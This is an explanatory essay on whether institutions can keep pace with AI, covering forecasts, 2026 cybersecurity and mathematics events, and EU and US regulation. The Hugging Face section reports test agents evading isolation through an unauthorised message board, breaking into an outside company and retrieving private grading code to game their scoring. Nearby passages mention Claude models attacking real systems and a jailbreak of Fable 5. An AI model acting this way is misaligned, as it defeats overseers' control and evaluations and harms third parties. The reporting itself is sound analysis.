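Drug trials illustrate the new approach of Kapoor and colleagues. Sceptics often say only that AI may find drugs quickly but trials will still take years. The researchers go on to ask whether regulators could speed up testing, for example by allowing more of it to be done in computer simulations.

Removing bottlenecks to get the benefits of AI sooner may leave society less time to adapt. Faster vaccine trials would help society respond to a new disease, but faster adoption of AI by banks and ministries could bring mistakes sooner. Reformers would therefore have to choose carefully which delays to remove.

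### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, agree that people and institutions change slowly, so they want society to start preparing now. They think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

Their argument starts with the supply of research labour. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the computing power available to run AI grows 2.5-fold a year and the amount needed for the same work falls about tenfold, so AI labour grows about 25-fold a year. This growth has little effect while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort starts to grow far faster than it ever has.

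MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, allowing for diminishing returns, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of progress in that time. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once AI catches up with people, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

Because research also needs laboratories, experiments and patients, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten. The conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. But the tenfold allowance is assumed rather than measured, and it treats slow experiments as something that enough extra thinking can make up for. Where researchers have to wait for a result, the wait limits how much extra thinking can speed up the research, as Amdahl's law describes.

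A better reply, from MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that scientific fields can advance separately, rather than as successive steps in a single process. Mathematics can advance while particle physicists wait for a new accelerator. If nine fields out of ten stopped and the tenth went a hundred times faster, the average pace would still be ten times today's. They expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. Even in slower fields, AI could choose better experiments and get more out of old data.

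Progress in such a century would be very uneven, with a great deal of new software and perhaps few new cures. Most people's lives might change less than their great-grandparents' did in the last century. That partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's side, but uneven progress also creates dangers, because the people who have to control the new technology do not get faster as it advances.

To show how this would feel, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place ten times faster. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would not think or talk any faster, so it would be like living through the century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, and history could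 take a different course. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

### Viruses and vaccines

AI can speed up a danger much more than its remedy, even if it helps equally with the thinking behind each. Suppose a hostile group needs 1,000 days to make a new virus, 900 to design it and 100 for the laboratory work. A vaccine takes 500 days, 100 for design and 400 to test it, manufacture it and inject it into people. Suppose also that the authorities learn of the plan on the first day and know exactly which virus to expect. Then AI makes all design work instantaneous:

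| | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make the virus | 1,000 days | 100 days | 10 times |
| Time to protect people | 500 days | 400 days | 1.25 times |
| When protection is ready | 500 days early | 300 days late | |

The numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on how much of each project is thinking. If the group needed 600 days for laboratory work, it would still take 600 days with AI, and the vaccine would be ready in time. So Amdahl's law can also protect society from attackers, if the practical work is hard and AI does not make it easier. But in reality the authorities would probably learn of the virus much later, perhaps only when people fell ill.

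Institutional schedules can add to the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced the results of their final trial. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason may have been a rule requiring the agency to publish notice of such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Better vaccine design would not shorten that notice period, but officials could change the rule before the next epidemic.

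The example also suggests starting with defences that don't depend on knowing which virus is coming, because most of the slow work can then be done beforehand. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new pathogens and installing far-ultraviolet lamps, which can disinfect indoor air. Remedies can lag behind in computer security too, where Anthropic reports that AI already finds serious software flaws faster than people can fix them.

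### Can the problems wait for superintelligence?

Many people who expect superintelligence think the only problem society has to solve in advance is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They reason that a superintelligent AI with other goals could take over, and then no other preparation would matter, whereas people could ask an aligned one to solve their remaining problems.

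MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. There is little point in spending years on a search for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology for later. But they think other problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence can help, or that the best chance to solve them will have passed by then. They call the most important decisions of the period "grand challenges":

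| Grand challenge | Example | Why it may not wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with goals of their own disempower people | It could happen before aligned superintelligence exists |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered viruses or swarms of insect-sized drones | Weaker AI could be enough to create them |
| Concentration of power | An automated army obeys a single leader | It could happen early, and the leader could block later remedies |
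| Locked-in values | A regime copies its beliefs into AI officials who never waver | Later generations may be unable to undo it |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that ignore safety outgrow careful ones | Rivals have less reason to agree once one is ahead |
| Digital minds | Legislators decide whether AI systems have rights | Early laws and habits may last |
| Space | One country claims most of the solar system's resources | The first arrivals may be impossible to dislodge |
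| Public reasoning | AI produces persuasive falsehoods for each listener | It could spread before people have AI tools to counter it |

The list also includes sharing the new wealth and "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody has yet imagined. It is speculative, some items are much more remote than others, and the reasons for acting early vary in strength.

The case for acting early is strongest when waiting would leave nobody able to use the remedy. If a small group used fairly advanced AI to seize a government, it would probably also control the superintelligence that came later, so its opponents could not use that system to restore democracy. Similarly, even the best medical advice cannot help people who have already died in an epidemic.

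Time lags are another good reason. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and leaders elected just before an intelligence explosion may stay in office throughout it. AI might shorten the negotiations, and MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI diplomats that find deals people would miss. But parliaments would still have to ratify those deals, and presidents would have to trust what the AIs had agreed.

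MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about precedents is less convincing. They note that countries may soon reach major new agreements on space, and that the last important one has survived nearly unchanged for almost sixty years. That is a reason to get the rules right, but any mistakes in them could last just as long. Early rules also run into the Collingridge dilemma, since people have to write them when they know least about the technology. Conditional rules might help, such as the limits they suggest on claiming resources in space, which would take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

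They also argue that rivals can agree to share power only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose that after superintelligence arrives, a country has a 20% chance of controlling all the world's resources and an 80% chance of controlling none. Its average share is 20%, the same as under a treaty that guarantees it 20%. It should still prefer the treaty if the first 20% is worth more to it than the last, which seems likely when the first 20% secures its survival. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

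This explains why rivals might sign such a treaty, but not why the winner would keep to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very difficult. If superintelligence gave one country overwhelming power, the others would need a way to enforce the treaty that still worked afterwards.

People must also be able and willing to use an aligned superintelligence. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Leaders might ignore correct advice they disliked. If organisations are slow to adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, they will also be slow to adopt the solutions it offers.

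### Does harm have to wait for diffusion?

The dispute is partly about how AI becomes more capable. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation inside a research laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has to learn much of what it lacks from use in the real world. If so, customers and regulators would see AI improving, and their own pace would limit how fast it improved. If AI could instead learn enough from simulations and problems with checkable answers, people outside the laboratory might see little of its progress until late in its development.

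A deeper disagreement is about what has to happen before AI can do harm. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the 2025 essay, argues that AI must diffuse widely to cause mass unemployment, because thousands of firms must reorganise before they can do without most of their workers, whereas a single capable group could engineer a virus. AI could cause such a catastrophe just by making a pathogen easier to design and produce, even if it never acted on its own. The critique accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about how slowly the labour market will change, but holds that the slowness of institutions is not evidence about AI itself.

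Narayanan and Kapoor's own distinctions make the objection harder to answer. They write that risks arise at deployment, that deployment is not diffusion, and that developers can now deploy new abilities instantly. A dangerous ability could therefore reach a malicious user on the day of release, decades before most companies had learned to use the same model well. Regulators and lawsuits slow adoption by hospitals but not by terrorist groups. Some attacks can also exploit technology that is already widespread. For example, a hacker needs nothing from a power company except its existing internet connection.

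They do have a separate answer, that people can control AI and limit misuse without stopping its development. In their 2025 guide, they say their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. That is fair, but it means evidence of slow adoption doesn't show that society is safe from misuse. Protection from misuse would require working safeguards on the models and strong defences outside them.

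Whether to restrict access to powerful AI depends on whether it must be widely adopted before it can do most of its harm. Narayanan opposes keeping it in a few hands, because this concentrates power and makes the eventual shock more sudden. Wide access gives society useful practice if most harm requires wide adoption, but that practice may be too dangerous if a single user can kill millions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many people to have access to superintelligent advice, but would withhold dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons.

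Some evidence could settle parts of the dispute before a disaster happens. Researchers could track how many hours people use AI at work, how much organisations change because of it and whether drug approvals get faster. If these measures changed greatly within two or three years of a jump in AI's abilities, the forecast that economic change will take decades would look wrong. To assess the risk of misuse, researchers could safely test whether people with little training complete difficult laboratory tasks much better with AI than without it. If a model caused serious harm while its developer was still only testing it, that would be especially strong evidence that AI can be dangerous before it is widely used.

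Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually won debates against people. Neither settles the matter, because Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is with trained teams that use simple software, and changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests. If AI clearly outperformed trained people at both tasks, however, it would be harder to argue that human limits rarely hold back performance, and the power to influence an election or a government might not depend on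 slow changes in the wider economy.

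## What happened when AI abilities jumped in 2026?

Events in 2026 also provide evidence of how quickly people can respond to AI. Within a few months, AI systems became much better at finding software flaws and proving theorems, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. None of these systems was superintelligent, but each event required some group of people to notice a sudden change, make a decision and do a lot of work.

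### Finding flaws and fixing them

Most large programs contain vulnerabilities, mistakes that could let an attacker read private messages or take over the machine, for example. Finding them used to take skilled people a long time. On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic had not released the model to the public because it thought nobody yet had strong enough safeguards against misuse.

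Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The AI model found one flaw in wolfSSL, encryption code that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and set up a fake bank site that looked genuine.

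Organisations fixed vulnerabilities quickly when they owned the code and had staff to do the work. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

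Open-source software, which anyone can use and modify, was harder to repair because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. For each suspected flaw, somebody has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a report. The maintainers then write and release a patch, and users have to install it. The security site Openwall (2026) quotes the counts of reports and patches from Anthropic's public dashboard in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November:

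| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. If new reports stopped and patching continued at that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken or duplicates, and others describe bugs that the maintainers see no need to fix.

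VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwhelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted just 217 flaws that Anthropic's ledger marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without a recorded fix. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, Anthropic's total of 629 fixes is much higher because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report.

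Patching was slow but had not stalled, and both the total and the trend depend on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between 8 September and 2 November, and called the results damning. Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the 421 that VulnCheck's researcher Garrity (2026) examined in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

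Human checking and patching were both bottlenecks. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws, and Anthropic calls this review "the rate limiting step". Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for projects. Maintainers who join can get reports sooner, but they have to do more of the checking themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, Poireault reports. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are, which makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Among flaws that both Claude and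 maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Nobody outside the partner companies can tell how many of the ten thousand serious flaws those companies have repaired, because most of the affected software is private. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without seeing the details.

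Microsoft's public releases give some idea of what a large company can do. In October it published 1,415 security advisories, up from an average of about 100 a month before June, according to figures from Cisco's security researchers cited in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Every organisation that uses Microsoft's products then had to test and install the updates, so part of the bottleneck moved from Microsoft to its customers.

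### Did attackers take advantage?

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025 by another tracker's count. The company attributes most of the increase to AI. But vulnerabilities do harm only when attackers exploit them, and Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the share exploited stayed near 1.4%. One likely reason is that an attacker who already has one way into a system gains little from having more.

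However, a steady share of a growing total still means more exploited vulnerabilities. Google's researchers counted 141 from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total. Cisco's researchers found that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year, while published flaws rose 105%. VulnCheck saw no growth in exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to Bressers (2026). These organisations keep different lists, but even the higher estimates suggest that attacks have grown more slowly than discoveries.

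Attackers are also getting faster. For the flaws they exploited, the median time between publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to work out from patches which flaws they repair. If so, each patch could help attackers reach people who have not yet installed it. One group of attackers was exploiting a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its publication, and five more groups had joined within a week.

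The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responded in June with a directive that sets deadlines for fixing security flaws according to risk. Federal agencies must consider whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to fix the flaw. That would have been quick enough for the BeyondTrust flaw, but the directive does not bind hospitals or private companies.

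The flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported carry a different risk, which is that somebody else could find them. Garrity warned that this becomes more likely the longer a finding waits. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in the company's ledger rose from 2 to about 1,670, though this may be partly because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. If other defenders can find the same flaws, attackers with similar models probably can too. So far attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

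The present rush may also be temporary. Cisco's researchers expect the number of new discoveries to level off once AI has searched old code. In that case, defenders would need to get through a few years of unusually heavy work without a disaster.

### The PHP emergency

In October, defenders had to respond within hours to two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October for the flaws, which security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in its *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

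By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation. The response seems to have been fast enough, although the defenders may also have been lucky.

Limiting access was a sensible way to gain time. A website that strangers cannot reach is much harder to attack, so its staff can install the update safely, though the site goes some hours without visitors. The organisations could do this because they had people on duty who understood the danger and had the authority to act, unlike a small business whose website nobody has touched in years.

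The emergency involved two flaws that everyone agreed were urgent. The same staff could not stop all their other work for each of the 1,415 advisories that Microsoft published that month. Short, intense efforts like this work well for rare emergencies but would wear people out if they became routine.

### Mathematicians and machine proofs

AI progress in mathematics was just as sudden. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

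Results like these could easily have caused a backlog like the one in software security. Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, which can take months even for proofs far shorter than the 17-million-line one Alpöge released. Reading that one at a line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to read it that way. The checking program confirms that each step follows from the axioms of mathematics or from results already proved, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Lean's community ran several independent checks and certified the result the next day. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, later used separate computer checks to confirm both this proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines that had appeared on 25 November.

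AI has also made it easier to check old mathematics. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents directed by its staff did the work in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

Checking kept up in mathematics because it needed almost no human labour. In software, a computer can often confirm that a program crashes, but it is harder to automate judging whether an attacker could reach the faulty code or whether a patch would break something else. Even in mathematics, people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means and decide who deserves credit. When OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, a committee of five outside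 experts accepted it within weeks but said that the earlier human work on which the proof relied had not received proper credit.

Mathematicians have found questions of credit and purpose much harder to settle. On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a proxy for the real aim of understanding.

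An October result in theoretical computer science illustrates the kind of work that matters on this view. An internal Anthropic model found a proof that two basic computing problems have faster solutions than most experts had thought possible. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. People may still have plenty of such work to do after AI finds an answer, though it is uncertain for how long.

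The medallists noticed the change early and stated their position clearly, but they could not make the companies change course. The proofs of the local smoothing conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis both came after their statement. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed that AI had contributed.

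Mathematicians can probably take their time over this, because a theorem stays true when the wrong author gets the credit, and journals can correct the record later. The loss of understanding that worries Tao and colleagues could be more serious, because students who never learned to work on hard problems could not easily teach the next generation to do it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score the test. According to OpenAI, five agents also used other agents' work to run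 commands on the company's own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

The incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks arise at deployment. The harm reached an outside company, Hugging Face, during a test, and customers, regulators and insurers had no part in the decision to run it. The harm was nowhere near catastrophic, but Hugging Face's only protections were the developer's precautions and its own security, and both failed.

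Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

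Outside experts at METR published their report within weeks of the attack, and OpenAI publicly called the break-in a "warning shot". Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This is roughly the response one would hope for after a near miss, though it relied on the companies' cooperation.

The legal response took longer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. That is quick by legal standards, since a state needs time to gather evidence. But at the pace Anthropic reports, the length of the tasks AI can complete would have about doubled in that time, and a judgment could be years away. Governments can act faster when they already have a suitable legal power, as the US government did in June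 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

The main obstacle in this case was access to information. Hugging Face could study the attack on its own systems, but only OpenAI had full records of what its agents had done and why. Investigators and prosecutors would have needed OpenAI's help or a court order to learn much about why the agents acted as they did. If an AI developer concealed a similar incident, the authorities might not begin to respond until another occurred.

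### Would a general jump be similar?

These events were easier to deal with than the arrival of superintelligence would be. Someone who finds a flaw in curl can report it to Stenberg, and someone who doubts a proof can check it in Lean. But there is no equivalent person to tell when AI begins to displace accountants or persuade voters, and no program can check whether a government has responded correctly.

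The problems also came mostly one field at a time. Anthropic estimates that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, but a long queue can stretch the wait to years. Suppose a government needs a month to deal with an AI emergency, and eight arrive together in fields such as banking, biology and policing. If the same ministers and experts must handle them one at a time, they will finish the last one after eight months. A general jump in AI's abilities would produce many such queues, often for the same people.

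Project Glasswing also gave defenders a head start, because Anthropic had the strongest model and chose to share it with them before releasing it. In May, Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models soon. A developer in a close race might not delay its release to give defenders time, and one that released its model openly could not withdraw it.

However, defenders only had to fix the 1.4% of flaws that attackers would use. Nobody can predict exactly which ones those will be, but the four questions in the US directive are a reasonable start, and governments could set similar priorities for other dangers. More general AI could also take over much of the work that now delays the response. For example, it might test patches as reliably as Lean checks proofs. This kind of help would be greatest in fields where a computer can recognise a good solution.

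Software flaws and theorems are also easier to deal with because they do not change while people work on them, so a maintainer who needs an extra week still faces the same bug. An AI system with its own goals, however, could look for another route whenever people closed one off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave a small example of this when they found a way to communicate despite their supposed isolation.

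## Can governments and laws move fast enough?

California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under laws it already had. Where no suitable law exists, legislators have to write one, which usually takes years. Governments can act much faster by executive order. The United States did so in June 2026, but on uncertain legal authority, and the public still cannot read the testing rules that followed.

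### The European AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. It entered into force about 40 months later, on 1 August 2024, but companies did not have to comply with most of it immediately. The obligations begin in stages, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025, and those for "high-risk" systems were due in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

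An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days before the high-risk deadline and postponed it. The high-risk rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. An employer that screens job applicants with AI will therefore not have to follow the rules until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

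AI changed a great deal in the meantime, as the growing length of the tasks it can complete suggests. If that length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. METR originally put the doubling time at about seven months, compared with the four that Anthropic now reports. Over the 40 months between the proposal and the Act's entry into force, the two rates give:

2^(40/7) ≈ 50

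2^(40/4) ≈ 1,000

At the slower rate, AI that could do a one-minute task when the Commission made its proposal could do a 50-minute task by the time the Act came into force. At the faster rate, it could do a 17-hour task. During the 16-month postponement for stand-alone systems, the length of task AI can do would grow another fivefold at the slower rate or sixteenfold at the faster one.

The faster rate seems closer to recent progress in AI research. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could complete only research tasks that take seconds, and that they can now complete tasks that take experts hours or days. Going from 30 seconds to eight hours, for instance, is a 960-fold increase in about three years.

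Task length is only a rough measure of what a law has to handle. METR measures it mostly on software problems with clear answers, whereas much of the AI Act concerns how organisations treat people. If an employer's software unfairly rejects women, the harm is the same whether the software uses a model from 2021 or 2026, so a rule against it stays useful. Task length can also understate a change. If a model becomes just good enough to guide an amateur through making a virus, it creates a new problem for the law, even if the tasks it can complete are barely longer than before.

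Legislators can also update a bill while they debate it. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, these models became a central subject of the negotiations, and the final Act has a chapter on them.

Amending the Act was much quicker than passing it. The Digital Omnibus, which amended it, entered into force about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The EU can evidently legislate in about a year when a harm is specific and few people would defend it.

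The high-risk rules are harder to apply because somebody has to decide which systems they cover. The Commission's guidelines on this were still in draft in late July, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. If the August deadline had stood, companies would have had to comply without final guidance. The delay was reasonable for them, but job applicants and borrowers will wait another 16 months for the rules' protection.

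### The June export controls

American officials acted far more quickly after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and its hacking abilities |
| 21 May | President Trump withdraws a draft order on testing new models |
| 2 June | Trump signs a milder version |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
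| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

The draft would reportedly have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government up to 90 days before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), Trump was worried that the draft would hold American companies back in competition with China. The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), reduced the period to at most 30 days. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for this early sharing. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide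 which models the framework covers. The order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing a model.

Ten days later, the government used a different power. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of those safeguards, known as a jailbreak. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

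The government noticed a problem, decided what to do and acted within three days of the models' release. That is about as fast as anyone could expect a government to respond to a dangerous AI system. But it is far from clear that these models were dangerous. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak's results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

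When the restrictions ended, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers with access to Amazon's report could repeat the test. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

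If Anthropic is right, the government restricted a model over abilities that were already widely available. Officials who have to decide in a day or two will sometimes make this kind of mistake, and it may be worth accepting. Customers lost a useful product for 19 days, but if the model had really been able to disable a power grid, taking a month to study it carefully could have allowed much greater harm. A fast decision is therefore defensible, provided that officials have clear authority to make it and check it soon afterwards.

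### An uncertain legal basis

The Commerce Department did not publish the order or explain its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, where the goods might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. By contrast, the June order concerned every foreign national in the world.

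Nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before, and it is doubtful that the law allows it. When someone in Paris asks Claude a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. Export controls have not traditionally covered this remote use. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

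An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses another route, adding the models themselves to the list of controlled goods. A Biden administration rule would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The rule would have been a clearer basis for controlling who could obtain a copy of the weights, although it would not have applied to ordinary customers, who never receive one.

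None of this slowed the government down, because Anthropic complied at once. A company that refused could have gone to court. A separate Just Security article from June argues that judges would quickly block a compulsory licensing system with no basis in legislation. Officials may therefore be able to act within hours, but if a company doesn't cooperate, their action may last only until a judge hears the case.

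### Secret rules and sudden reversals

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on schedule, but have not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, the policy expert Conner (2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. In early November, the Trump administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

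Some secrecy makes sense. If the government published its tests of hacking ability, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn what the government considers most dangerous. This justifies classifying the tests, but not the procedure for using them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies have seen the rules, while most open-source developers have not. Small developers who haven't seen the rules cannot prepare for a review.

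Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes a hypothetical administration that lets its own party use a new model before an election and keeps it from the other party. There is no evidence this has happened. But under the order, the government helps select the "trusted partners" that get a model early, and the public cannot check its choices.

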